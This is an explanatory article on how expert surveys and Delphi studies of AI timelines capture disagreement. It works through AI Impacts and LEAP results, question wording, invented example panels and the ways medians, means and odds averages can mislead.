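# Reporting disagreement in expert surveys on AI timelines and impacts

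## Expert surveys on AI and what a median leaves out

Expert surveys on artificial intelligence (AI) ask people who know the field when machines will reach some level of ability, and how that will affect work, safety and public life. Nobody can measure the answers in advance, so researchers use expert elicitation, which is any structured procedure for obtaining experts' judgements, usually as dates or probabilities.

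Most readers see the result of an expert survey as a single number. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted by language models under human direction, gives 2047 as the median date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than humans. That median comes from a 2023 survey of thousands of researchers who had published AI papers, and it is 13 years earlier than the median from a survey one year before. The median for full automation of labour (FAOL), when machines could carry out every occupation better and more cheaply than humans, moved from 2164 to 2116. Each median summarises many answers and does not show whether the respondents agree.

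In the 2023 survey, researchers put their questions to a large group once. If they repeat the survey with other respondents, the headline result could change because experts have changed their minds or only because different people answered.

A Delphi study surveys the same group of experts over several rounds. The experts answer anonymously, see a summary of the panel's answers, and may revise their own. *The Delphi Method* (Linstone and Turoff, 1975) describes the conventional form, in which a small team writes the questionnaire, summarises the replies and bases the next questionnaire on them. In a real-time Delphi, software summarises the replies continuously.

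A standing panel also keeps the same members, but over months or years. They answer related questions again as events unfold, mainly so that researchers can follow how each forecaster's view changes.

### Median, quartile and probability distribution

The median is the middle answer when the answers are sorted, or the point halfway between the two middle ones if there is an even number of answers. The lower and upper quartiles mark off the lowest and highest quarters of the answers. The interquartile range is the distance between the two quartiles and covers the middle half of the answers.

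A probability distribution is a list of possible outcomes with a probability for each, and the probabilities add up to 100%. An expert describes part of a distribution by giving advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance of never arriving.

In an early Delphi study, *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) gave a panel on science 49 possible breakthroughs and asked each member how probable each one was in each of several periods, the last of them open-ended. From each person's distribution for each breakthrough, they read off the approximate year by which that person gave it a 50% chance. They then took the median and quartiles of those years across the panel. For reliable weather forecasts, the median was 1975 and the quartiles were 1972 and 1988, so a quarter of the panel put the 50% year before 1972 and a quarter put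 it after 1988. This procedure loses information when it reduces each person's distribution to a single year, and again when it reduces the panel's years to a median.

A stable median can hide a change in opinion. In June 1963 and again in January 1964, Gordon and Helmer asked another panel for the probability of a major war within ten years. The median was 10% both times, but the quartiles were clearly lower the second time. Because the panel's membership had changed, they then looked at the people who had answered both questionnaires. None of them had raised their estimate, and the median reduction was a fifth of the original estimate.

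### Two panels with the same headline

In an invented example, twelve experts each name the year by which advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving. Six work at AI laboratories and answer 2028, 2029, 2030, 2031, 2055 and 2060. The other six work at universities and answer 2030, 2032, 2060, 2065, 2075 and 2100. A comparison panel of twelve has the same median.

| | Invented panel | Comparison panel |
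|---|---|---|
| Answers in order | 2028, 2029, 2030, 2030, 2031, 2032, 2055, 2060, 2060, 2065, 2075, 2100 | 2035, 2038, 2040, 2041, 2042, 2043, 2044, 2045, 2046, 2048, 2050, 2055 |
| Median | 2043.5 | 2043.5 |
| Quartiles | 2030 and 2062.5 | 2040.5 and 2047 |
| Interquartile range | 32.5 years | 6.5 years |
| Distance from the median to the nearest answer | 11.5 years | 0.5 years |

(Each quartile here is the midpoint between the third and fourth answers from one end. Statistical software uses several slightly different rules.)

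In the comparison panel, 2043.5 is a fair description of what the experts think. In the invented panel, it falls in the middle of a 23-year gap where nobody placed a date. Six experts expect an even chance by 2032, and six expect it in 2055 or later. The gap doesn't simply separate the two employers, since two laboratory experts are in the late group and two university experts are in the early one.

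Suppose a labour ministry wants a retraining scheme that takes ten years to build. Going by the comparison panel's answers, it could begin in 2030 and finish in 2040, since ten of the twelve experts give dates no earlier than that. The same timetable suits nobody on the invented panel, because it finishes at least eight years after the early camp's dates and at least fifteen years before the late camp's. With that panel, a sensible ministry would want a modest scheme it can put in place quickly, a larger one it can postpone, and an agreed sign for moving from one to the other. Sarma and colleagues recommend such triggers. One of their examples is AI systems that complete several-week software projects on their own, which would be a reason to revise the assumptions behind the later dates.

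The two panels are interchangeable for some decisions. In either panel, six experts would favor an even-odds bet that advanced AI will arrive before 2044, and six would bet against it. But few plans resemble such a bet. An even-chance date also doesn't rule out earlier arrival, so an expert who names 2060 may still see a real chance of arrival in the 2030s.

### From consensus to dissent

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s. According to *The Delphi Technique*, an overview of the method, its first notable use was in a Cold War project funded by the US Air Force. *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts* (Dalkey and Helmer, 1963) gave its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group. Anonymity was meant to replace committee discussion, where a persuasive speaker can win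 support for a bad argument. *Experiments in Group Prediction* (Dalkey, 1968) reported that opinions usually converged markedly from round to round.

Some of that convergence may come from the procedure. Gordon and Helmer, whose study drew 82 respondents over four rounds of questionnaires, judged that their science panel had reached a reasonable consensus on 10 of the 49 breakthroughs. They told the panel this and asked only those who disagreed to give reasons. *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions* (Helmer-Hirschberg, 1967) describes a similar rule, under which experts outside the interquartile range must defend or reconsider their answers. In the invented panel, the experts who said 2028, 2029, 2065, 2075 and 2100 would have to do so. Those who said 2032 and 2055 would not, although the panel divides between those two dates.

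The science panel's median date for the use of drugs to change personality moved from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983, with final quartiles of 1980 and 2000. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the item along the way, and the panel's membership had also changed. They only conjectured that the sharper wording had helped narrow the range, and they were even less sure about the shift in the median. RAND itself later published Sackman's *Delphi Assessment* (1974), which called conventional Delphi unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. Agreement at the end of a Delphi study is therefore weak evidence that the agreed date is right.

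Gordon and Helmer did report some minority views, though. Their panel on automation, which also had to estimate when a machine would be able to score above 150 on standard IQ tests, considered the unemployment that automation would cause. Almost all the panelists thought the problem was very serious. A third expected social upheaval, while the majority thought countermeasures would prevent severe disruption, and the study printed both views.

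Murray Turoff's Policy Delphi, from 1970, is a Delphi study meant to bring out opposing views and the reasons for them, not to reach agreement. *The art in policy Delphi practice* (Vicente-Oliva, 2025), a review of more than a hundred such studies, traces the method to a wish to include the ideas of different stakeholder groups, meaning groups of people who share a role or an interest.

Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025), in *Governing rapid technological change*, applied the Delphi method to European AI policy with 29 experts in 2024. Unlike the usual design, theirs let new experts join in the second round and shared only general findings from the first. The second questionnaire turned to concrete policy options, so the study could map positions but was poorly suited to tracking changes of mind. Only two respondents in the first round and one in the second came from industry, so one of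 the likely camps is barely represented. Citing a 2025 review by Alon and others, they found very few Delphi studies, if any, on specific mechanisms of AI governance.

A Policy Delphi invites disagreement, but somebody still has to find its pattern in the data. Warth, von der Gracht and Darkow (2013), in *A dissent-based approach for multi-stakeholder scenario development*, set out a procedure of five steps for this. Their 140 experts from 15 stakeholder groups had assessed controversial statements about electric vehicles in 2030, and they disagreed a good deal. Beiderbeck, Frevel and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing, conducting, and analyzing Delphi surveys*, later built four of the steps into a practical guide and recommended exploring the fifth. Together the five checks make up a dissent analysis:

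- The stakeholder-group check compares the answers of, say, laboratory staff and academics, to find out whether people in different roles give different forecasts.
- The desirability check sets the probability an expert gives to an event beside how much that expert would welcome it, to find out whether the forecasts are partly wishes.
- The outlier check takes away the answers that lie far from the rest and repeats the calculation, to find out whether the result depends on a few people.
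- The bipolarity check looks for answers that gather around two separate values, to find out whether the panel has split into camps that agree among themselves.
- The cluster check sorts experts by their pattern of answers across many questions, to find out whether there are camps that job titles do not reveal.

The checks can also find little disagreement. Beiderbeck and colleagues tried the first four on a study of 110 experts about the effects of COVID-19 on European football. Removing outliers made no significant difference to the consensus, and they saw little sign of strong bipolarity, though some stakeholder groups did differ. Warth and colleagues, by contrast, ended with seven scenarios that partly contradicted one another. The contrast supports Beiderbeck and colleagues' recommendation to look for both consensus and dissent in every Delphi study, since nobody knows beforehand which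 a panel will produce.

### Four things a spread of answers may mean

An analyst who finds a spread, or a gap like the one between 2032 and 2055, does not yet know what it means. The same twelve numbers could arise in at least four ways, each calling for a different response.

The experts may hold different beliefs about the world. Perhaps the early camp expects present methods to keep improving and the late camp expects them to stall. Sarma and colleagues consider this a large part of the real disagreement over AI. They say that people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Only evidence or argument can narrow this kind of spread, and a survey should report it unchanged.

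Respondents who give different dates may have read the question differently. If half the panel takes "advanced AI" to mean software that can do office work and the other half includes robots that can do plumbing, the two halves could expect the same future and still give dates decades apart. Gordon and Helmer suspected this problem when they reworded some of their items, and several respondents' comments supported their suspicion. The remedy in this case is a clearer question, and until someone has asked it, the spread of dates is not evidence that respondents disagree about AI.

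Experts' answers can also differ because their values differ. Beiderbeck and colleagues note that participants in forecasting surveys tend to rate developments they want as more likely, so the date someone gives can partly reflect their hopes or fears. But when a survey asks what governments should do, values belong in the answer, and two people who accept the same forecast may reasonably want different policies. Ojanen and colleagues asked separately how probable and how desirable a development was. Their panel found greater citizen participation in AI governance desirable but rather less probable, a difference that a single question combining the two would have obscured.

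Some answers are careless. Beiderbeck and colleagues' questionnaire took about 45 minutes, which they came to regard as the upper limit for their field, and they randomized the order of the statements partly because experts may put more effort into the early ones. On the invented panel, 2100 might be a considered forecast or a round number that a tired respondent typed to mean "a long way off". An analyst could usually tell which from a written reason. Without one, an analyst who deletes the answer risks discarding the most unusual argument on the panel.

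## Designing questions that can record disagreement

Much of what an analyst can learn from a spread of answers depends on choices researchers make before the survey starts, and the analyst can rarely fix a bad choice afterwards. Researchers choose how to define the event, whether to ask for one date or several, whether to accept "never" as an answer, whether to ask for reasons, what to record about each respondent and whom to invite.

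### The AI Impacts surveys

The longest series of such surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. Since 2016 it has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the team wrote to a random half of the recent authors at two large conferences, and 738 people took part, 17% of those contacted. In 2023 the team wrote to every author they could reach from five conferences and a journal, and 2,778 took part, or 15%.

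The survey had two questions about human-level AI. One was about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which concerns tasks, and the other was about full automation of labor (FAOL), which concerns occupations. Both included instructions to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible, whether or not anyone adopts it.

The newest round in the series is AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* (2026). Its respondents answered in December 2024, 21 months before the results came out in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies (10%), of which 1,580 remained after it removed people invited by mistake.

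| Survey | Respondents | Year with a 50% chance of HLMI | Year with a 50% chance of FAOL | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 |

(The last row follows Portfolio, which gives 2059 and not 2060 for HLMI in 2022. Grace and colleagues print both 2136 and 2138 for FAOL in 2016.)

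Far fewer people contributed to each date than the second column suggests, because AI Impacts gives most questions to a random part of the sample. In 2023, the HLMI date was based on 1,714 usable answers and the FAOL date on 774. Each date is the year in which an average of the respondents' probability curves reaches 50%. These dates are usually called medians, but they may differ from the middle respondent's own date.

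### One date or several

Suppose two experts both give advanced AI a 50% chance of arriving by 2060. One gives it a 10% chance by 2030 and a 90% chance by 2110, while the other gives it a 10% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. They disagree sharply about the 2030s, but if a survey collected only the 50% date, their answers would be identical.

Asking each expert for a single date shows how far apart their central estimates are, but not how uncertain each expert is, so an analyst cannot judge how serious the difference is. Experts who answer 2032 and 2055 contradict each other if each is sure to within five years, but they hold much the same view if both consider anything from 2028 to 2090 quite possible.

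The remedy is to ask for several quantiles, meaning the years by which the expert gives the event a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported two. Their median respondent gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance by about 2040–2050 and a 90% chance by 2075. AI Impacts asks for three pairs of a year and a probability. Between its 2016 and 2023 surveys, the 50% date for HLMI moved 14 years earlier, while the 10% date moved two years later, from 2025 to 2027, a change that the 50% dates alone would have missed.

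Extra questions also produce extra mistakes. In 2023, Grace and colleagues checked 17,793 sets of answers about milestones. They excluded 555 because the probabilities fell as the years went on, which is impossible for an event that only has to happen once, and another 568 because they were incomplete. Losing about 6% of the data is worthwhile because the extra questions make it possible to tell whether two experts really disagree.

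### Fixed years or fixed probabilities

To collect those pairs, researchers can fix the probabilities at 10%, 50% and 90% and ask the expert for the years, or fix the years and ask for the probabilities. AI Impacts randomly assigned each respondent to one form, so the two groups should have held the same opinions on average. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2040, while the fixed-years group gave it an even chance by 2057. The fixed-years form had also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022.

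Nobody knows which form comes closer to what the experts believe, but they are useful for different things. Fixed probabilities show where each expert's date falls, so a gap like the one between 2032 and 2055 is visible in the raw answers. Fixed years show how far apart the experts are about a particular deadline, which may be what a ministry wants to know. But fixed years are poor at separating experts who expect the event late. The last year in the HLMI question was 40 years away, so an expert who expects HLMI in 2100 and another who expects it in 2300 might both enter low percentages for all three years. Neither has named a 50% date, so any such date for them comes from the curve that the analyst fits.

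Mixing the two question forms can create apparent disagreement. If all respondents shared one opinion, but the wording led half of them to answer 2040 and the other half 2057, the combined answers would look like two camps. AI Impacts' published dates combine both forms, so anyone looking for camps in its data should first examine each form separately.

Other details of the answer form can affect answers even more. Grace and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Karger and others in which college graduates estimated the size of existential risks from AI. Their estimates were lower by a factor of nearly a million when the question showed them the odds of some other unlikely events. AI researchers are more used to numbers and may be less suggestible, but they could still be affected.

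### Why one population gives such different dates

The gap between HLMI and FAOL is larger than any effect of asking about fixed years. It was 69 years in 2023, three times the distance between the two camps on the invented panel. *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a copy of the project's results page, explains that some participants received the HLMI question and others the FAOL question. The assignment was random, so differences between the two groups can't plausibly explain a gap of that size, and it has to come from the questions.

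The gap is also in the wrong direction. If an occupation is a bundle of tasks, machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can do every occupation too, so FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI. The respondents put FAOL decades later. No individual gave contradictory answers, since the survey did not require anyone to answer both questions, but the group's two dates are inconsistent.

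Grace and colleagues say they do not know the reason, but they point out that the two questions differ in more than one word. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Respondents who got the FAOL question had first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Having just pictured the hardest case, they may well have given a later date for full automation. Some may also think that an occupation involves more than its tasks. AI Impacts could test these explanations by changing one feature at a time, but according to Portfolio, the cause was still unclear as of the fourth round.

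The most likely explanation is that many respondents have no settled date in mind and work one out from whatever the question brings to their attention, which would also explain the effect of fixed years. Their answers are still informative. Both dates moved earlier from 2022 to 2023 and again in 2024, which is reasonable evidence that the researchers came to expect faster progress. But between 2016 and 2022 the HLMI date moved one year earlier and the FAOL date 26 years later, so for that period even the direction of the change depends on the question. The survey therefore doesn't fully support a statement like "experts expect human-level AI in 2042".

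Papers that cite a survey can also easily misreport its wording. Sarma and colleagues mention the gap as a framing effect, but they describe HLMI as machines that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is Müller and Bostrom's definition and sets a much lower bar than AI Impacts' own.

Asking a question in several wordings can also show that a result is robust. AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) explains that everyone who completed the 2023 survey was asked two of four differently worded questions about outcomes as bad as human extinction. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. The figure therefore doesn't depend on one phrase, though a sceptic could reply that none of the four wordings tested the effect that Karger and others found.

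### "Never" and "already"

If a survey accepts only numbers, an expert who thinks advanced AI is impossible will skip the question or type something like 2500. The analyst then can't distinguish a belief that it can't happen from a belief that it will take centuries. AI Impacts accepted "never" and "infinity" as answers. In 2022, Grace and colleagues replaced these answers with the largest number of years that any other respondent gave. In 2023 they used 100,000,000 years instead, and found that the exact size of the number made no difference. Both methods include the sceptics in the average, but a report also has to state how many there were to keep them visible as a group.

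If a survey asks for several quantiles, an expert can answer "never" for some of them and give years for the others. Someone who sees a 30% chance that advanced AI never arrives can name the years by which its arrival is 10% and 50% likely, but has no year for 90%. A form with space for only one year would not record the difference between this person and someone who thinks advanced AI will never arrive.

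Questionnaires also need an option for respondents who think that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers about AGI, which it defined as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian press report, reports that 3.9% said AGI cannot be achieved and 22.3% said it already exists. The poll is small, but more than a quarter of its respondents could not have answered properly if it had asked only for a future year. Those who answered "already" also disagree with the rest about whether AGI exists now, which a forecast alone cannot record.

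### Reasons, wishes and facts about the respondent

If a survey doesn't ask for reasons, an analyst can see that two experts disagree but not why. An open text box reveals the most, but it takes the longest to fill in and to read. A closed question is a quicker substitute. Cybernews asked whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough, and 52.4% said that it does, 19.4% that present methods are enough and 26.2% that they might be. An analyst with the individual answers could check whether the people who expect AGI soon are also those who think present methods are enough. But a closed list contains only the reasons its writer thought of.

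Interviews lie at the other extreme. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers from universities and leading AI laboratories in August and September 2025. Twenty considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The researchers disagreed about timing and about what governments should do, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth. The interviews show what each camp thinks, but 25 people are too small a sample to show reliably how large each camp is in the field.

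If a question mixes forecasts with values, the two can't be separated later. AI Impacts asked respondents how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved, such as AI-made misinformation and authoritarian control. Grace and colleagues concede that a scenario may worry people because it would be disastrous, because it is likely, or both, and that their data cannot show which. Two researchers who both choose "substantial concern" may therefore disagree about how likely the scenario is and how bad it would be. Ojanen and colleagues' Delphi study avoids this problem by using separate ratings for probability and desirability.

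Questions about values should offer answers that distinguish opposing views. AI Impacts asked respondents which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. In the fourth round, according to Portfolio, 34% chose faster progress, 29% the current speed and 34% slower progress. Averaging those answers would suggest that respondents were content with the current speed, although only 29% chose it.

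An analyst can compare only the groups of respondents that the researchers recorded. AI Impacts has data on employer type, region of first degree, years in the field and citations. In 2023, respondents who took their first degree in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others did. If the survey had not asked where they studied, this difference would have been part of the unexplained spread. But fewer people complete longer forms, and in a small panel a few such facts can identify a person, which threatens the anonymity that a Delphi study promises. Employer type and main field are probably the minimum to record in a survey about AI.

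Another question worth copying is whether respondents think they disagree with their colleagues. Of 671 people in 2023, 44% thought they differed "not much" from the typical AI researcher about when HLMI would arrive, and only 10% thought they differed a lot. The actual forecasts varied very widely, so many of these people probably didn't know how divided their field is.

### Who gets an invitation

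However its questions are worded, a survey can't record the views of people it leaves out. If only the university experts on the invented panel had received the questionnaire, the median answer would be 2062.5, compared with 2030.5 if only the laboratory experts had received it. Both versions would still show a split between earlier and later dates, but the majority would favor later dates in the first and earlier dates in the second.

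AI Impacts draws its invitations from lists of published authors. This rule is clear and repeatable, and it keeps the organisers from choosing people whose views they know, but it misses people who don't publish. Portfolio notes that the researchers behind the fourth survey think staff of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues the survey draws from. If the divide that Field and colleagues found holds generally, the survey includes too few people from one side of it.

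People can also exclude themselves from a survey. *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the 2023 results on a discussion forum, where a reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI risk may never have opened the survey. Grace and colleagues had tried to prevent this by describing the topic only as the future of AI progress, sending at least four reminders, and offering $50, after a trial in which payment clearly raised the response rate. They also compared random samples of 369 people who replied and 589 who did not. People working in industry were only 61% as common among those who replied as among those who did not, and authors with over 1,000 citations were less likely than average to respond. Only about one respondent in ten had thought "a great deal" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, which counts against the idea that activists filled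 the sample. But the invitations linked to earlier surveys, so recipients could have learned more about the topic before deciding whether to respond. The comparison also covered jobs, regions and careers but not the opinions of people who didn't reply, so the objection is weakened but not refuted.

Recruiting through personal contacts produces a stronger bias. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech press report, describes a series of filmed interviews about AI risk with current and former staff of three leading laboratories. The organisers, Palisade Research, admit that they approached people they knew, that most of those who agreed had something to say, and that safety teams are over-represented. Such interviews can document an opinion in detail but can't show how common it is.

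### The dispute over LEAP's three scenarios

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that it surveys monthly. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the institute's main report on the panel, the experts include computer scientists, economists and technologists. Members of the public and superforecasters (people selected for their measured record of accurate forecasts) also answer the surveys.

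Most of LEAP's questions have answers that can be checked later, so it will eventually be clear which of two disagreeing camps was right. For Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists predicted when AI would complete, with 80% success, software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. On another question, about the best score on a set of hard programming problems, the median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* (2026) reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

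In its first survey, LEAP also tried to capture the general level of progress with three scenarios for the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid. Even in the slow one, AI could do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and household robots in some modern homes could make coffee and unload a dishwasher. Panelists predicted what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, pick each scenario as the best match for reality. The institute at first reported the average answers as probabilities, giving a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress.

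In November 2025, critics on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that there was no option for progress slower than the slow scenario. They argued that this made the slow scenario look like the lowest reasonable expectation.

One of the report's authors replied there, in a personal capacity, that panelists were looking for the best match, so the slow scenario also covered anything slower, and that the instructions had acknowledged that people might disagree with the labels. The author added that more scenarios would have made the survey longer and the answers worse, that other LEAP questions covered a wider range, and that some people had complained that the slow scenario had already come true. This is a fair defence of the question as a forced choice. But an expert who expects AI to stall and one who expects capable household robots still end up under the same label, and a survey of AI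 timelines ought to record that disagreement.

The critics also objected that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be ambiguous and that 60% of the panel will vote "rapid" could enter 60%. So could an expert who sees a 60% chance of progress so dramatic that everyone will vote "rapid" and a 40% chance that nobody will, by averaging the two outcomes. The answer mixes an expert's uncertainty about AI with a guess about how much the panel will disagree, and nobody can separate them afterwards.

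The author argued that the panel's later vote gives the question a checkable outcome, which makes it possible to reward good forecasts, but agreed to add the words "best matching" to the results. The institute later revised the wording further. The report now says the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario as the closest match, according to a note on the institute's announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. That wording is accurate but less quotable. In a December blog post, Wladawsky-Berger (2025) still gave the figure simply as a 23% chance.

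### A question rewritten

A common form of the timelines question reads: "In what year will AI reach human level?" Below it is a box for one year. Respondents have to decide for themselves what "human level" means, whether robots count, and whether the year should be the most likely one or the one with an even chance. A better version could run as follows:

1. Consider software that can do any job now done entirely at a computer, as well as a typical worker in that job and at no greater cost. Physical work does not count. Think about what is possible, whether or not employers use it. Does such software exist today?
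2. If not, how likely is it to exist by the end of 2030, 2040, 2050, 2070 and 2100? How likely is it that it will never exist?
3. By what year does it have a 50% chance of existing? You may answer "never".
4. What is the main reason for your answer, and what would change your mind?
5. Where do you mainly work: an AI laboratory, another company, a university, government or elsewhere?

Respondents state the same belief in both forms in items 2 and 3, so an analyst can see which experts change their answer with the wording. A random half of respondents should get item 3 first, in case the list of years in item 2 influences the date they give. A separate question about physical work would show whether the late dates come from people who had robots in mind.

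Suppose the twelve experts on the invented panel kept their dates under the new definition. Four of them would give at least a 50% chance by 2030, six by 2040, still six by 2050, and ten by 2070. The split would appear in the answers to item 2 as the same count for 2040 and 2050.

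## Combining forecasts into one figure and the effect of extreme answers

Most readers of a survey want one figure, so someone has to choose a rule for combining the dates or probabilities that respondents give. That choice can matter as much as the wording of the question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 655 people how likely AI is to cause human extinction, or a similarly severe loss of human power, within 100 years. The mean answer was 14.4% and the median was 5%.

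### Rules for dates and rules for probabilities

In the formulas below, n is the number of experts, and x₁ to xₙ are their dates, earliest first. Fᵢ(t) is the probability that expert i gives to arrival by year t. Qᵢ(p) is its inverse, the year by which expert i gives arrival a probability of p. For a single event, pᵢ is expert i's probability, and oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ) expresses it as odds, so 10% becomes 1/9.

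| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Mean | (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) / n |
| Median | the middle x, or the point halfway between the two middle ones |
| Trimmed mean, without the k earliest and k latest dates | (xₖ₊₁ + … + xₙ₋ₖ) / (n − 2k) |
| Average of probabilities at each date | F(t) = (F₁(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n |
| Average of quantiles | Q(p) = (Q₁(p) + … + Qₙ(p)) / n |
| Geometric mean of odds | o = the n-th root of (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ), and the probability is o / (1 + o) |

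Suppose one expert gives an event a 10% chance and another gives it 90%. The mean and median are both 50%. Their odds are 1/9 and 9, which have a geometric mean of 1, equivalent to a probability of 50%. Two experts who both answer 50% produce the same results, so the combined figure can't show whether the experts strongly disagreed or were both unsure.

The rules give different results when opinions are lopsided. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, compares a pair of forecasts of 1% and 10% with a pair of 0.1% and 10%. The plain average hardly changes, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although one forecast is now ten times lower. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. That is an advantage if the expert has good grounds for saying 0.1%, and a drawback if people who write very small numbers are merely overconfident. The rule also gives every expert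 a veto, since a single answer of 0% makes the combined probability 0%. (If someone else answers 100%, the result is undefined.)

An analyst who has each expert's whole probability curve can average either the dates at each probability (the quantiles) or the probabilities at each date. Suppose that, of the two experts on either side of the gap in the invented panel, the one who says 2032 is 90% confident of a date between 2028 and 2036, and the one who says 2055 is 90% confident of a date between 2051 and 2059. Averaging the quantiles gives a 90% range of 2039.5 to 2047.5, which is as narrow as either expert's own range and contains only years that both consider very unlikely. Averaging the probabilities gives a curve that rises to just under 50% by 2036, stays almost flat until 2051 and then rises again, so both experts' dates remain visible.

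Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, call averaging quantiles "a very common and rather severe mistake" when the aim is to combine distributions. They compared the methods on 49 studies in which 530 experts had answered questions with known answers. One question was how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The answer was 200. The average of 48 experts' medians was 533, while the median of their averaged distributions was close to 200. Over 570 questions, averaging medians typically produced 1.46 times the error of averaging the distributions first.

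Asking experts for a range is therefore worthwhile even if the report will print only one number. But the comparison doesn't apply directly to AI surveys, which ask about events decades away and often use the median of the experts' dates rather than the mean.

### One extreme answer on the invented panel

The expert's answer of 2100 affects each of the three rules for dates very differently. The trimmed mean in this table leaves out the earliest date and the latest date.

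| Answers | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 2049.6 | 2046.7 | 2043.5 |
| 2100 changed to 3000 | 2124.6 | 2046.7 | 2043.5 |
| 2100 removed | 2045.0 | 2043.6 | 2032 |
| 2028 removed instead | 2051.5 | 2048.7 | 2055 |

If this expert had typed 3000, the mean would be 75 years later, well beyond anyone else's date on the panel. The median would not change, because it depends on the order of the answers and not on how late the last one is. This is the usual reason for preferring the median, and it is a good reason when the answers are dates.

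Removing the same expert, by contrast, moves the mean by less than five years but lowers the median from 2043.5 to 2032. If the expert who said 2028 leaves instead, the median rises to 2055. The median of all twelve answers is the midpoint of the 23-year gap between the two camps, but when one expert leaves, it becomes the sixth of eleven answers, which belongs to the camp that lost no one. On the comparison panel, where the answers near the middle are a year apart, removing the earliest or latest answer moves the median by only half a year.

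The median is thus a safe choice when one answer may be far too large, but it is unstable when a panel is split. If the invented panel answered again next year without its most sceptical member, a newspaper could report that experts had brought their forecast forward by more than eleven years, though nobody had changed their mind. The trimmed mean is steadier, moving by about three years at most in these tests, but it still falls in the gap.

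### Four groups and the year 5000

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom put the same questions to 549 people in four groups and received 170 responses. They asked for the years by which HLMI, in their less demanding sense, had a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of existing. Respondents could choose any year up to 5000 or tick a box marked "never". The table gives the results for the 50% date. The standard deviation measures how far answers lie from their mean and gives distant answers extra weight.

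| Group | Responses | Median | Mean | Standard deviation in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 | 2048 | 2092 | 166 |
| Conferences on AGI | 72 | 2040 | 2073 | 144 |
| Greek association for AI | 26 | 2050 | 2097 | 200 |
| 100 most cited AI authors | 29 | 2050 | 2072 | 110 |
| All | 170 | 2040 | 2081 | 153 |

In every group the mean is decades later than the median. Müller and Bostrom attribute this to the fact that respondents can't give a date much earlier than the present but can give one centuries away. One respondent who switched from 2050 to 5000 would move the mean of the whole sample by about 18 years and push the standard deviation above 200. So even with a standard deviation of 153 years, most of these experts could have been within a few decades of one another, with a handful far away. For the 90% date, the mean was 2183, the median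 was 2075 and the standard deviation was 396 years.

The choice of average changes the order of the groups. The most cited authors' median forecast for HLMI was ten years later than that of the people at the AGI conferences, but their mean forecast was one year earlier. The overall median is also the same as that of the AGI group, which supplied 72 of the 170 responses. When an analyst pools all the answers, the group with the most responses has the most influence.

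The dates in Müller and Bostrom's abstract are medians, but its estimate of a one-in-three chance that machine superintelligence will be bad or extremely bad for humanity is the sum of two means, 13% and 18%. The paper labels both kinds of average correctly, but the abstract doesn't identify the one-in-three figure as based on means.

### How AI Impacts averages curves

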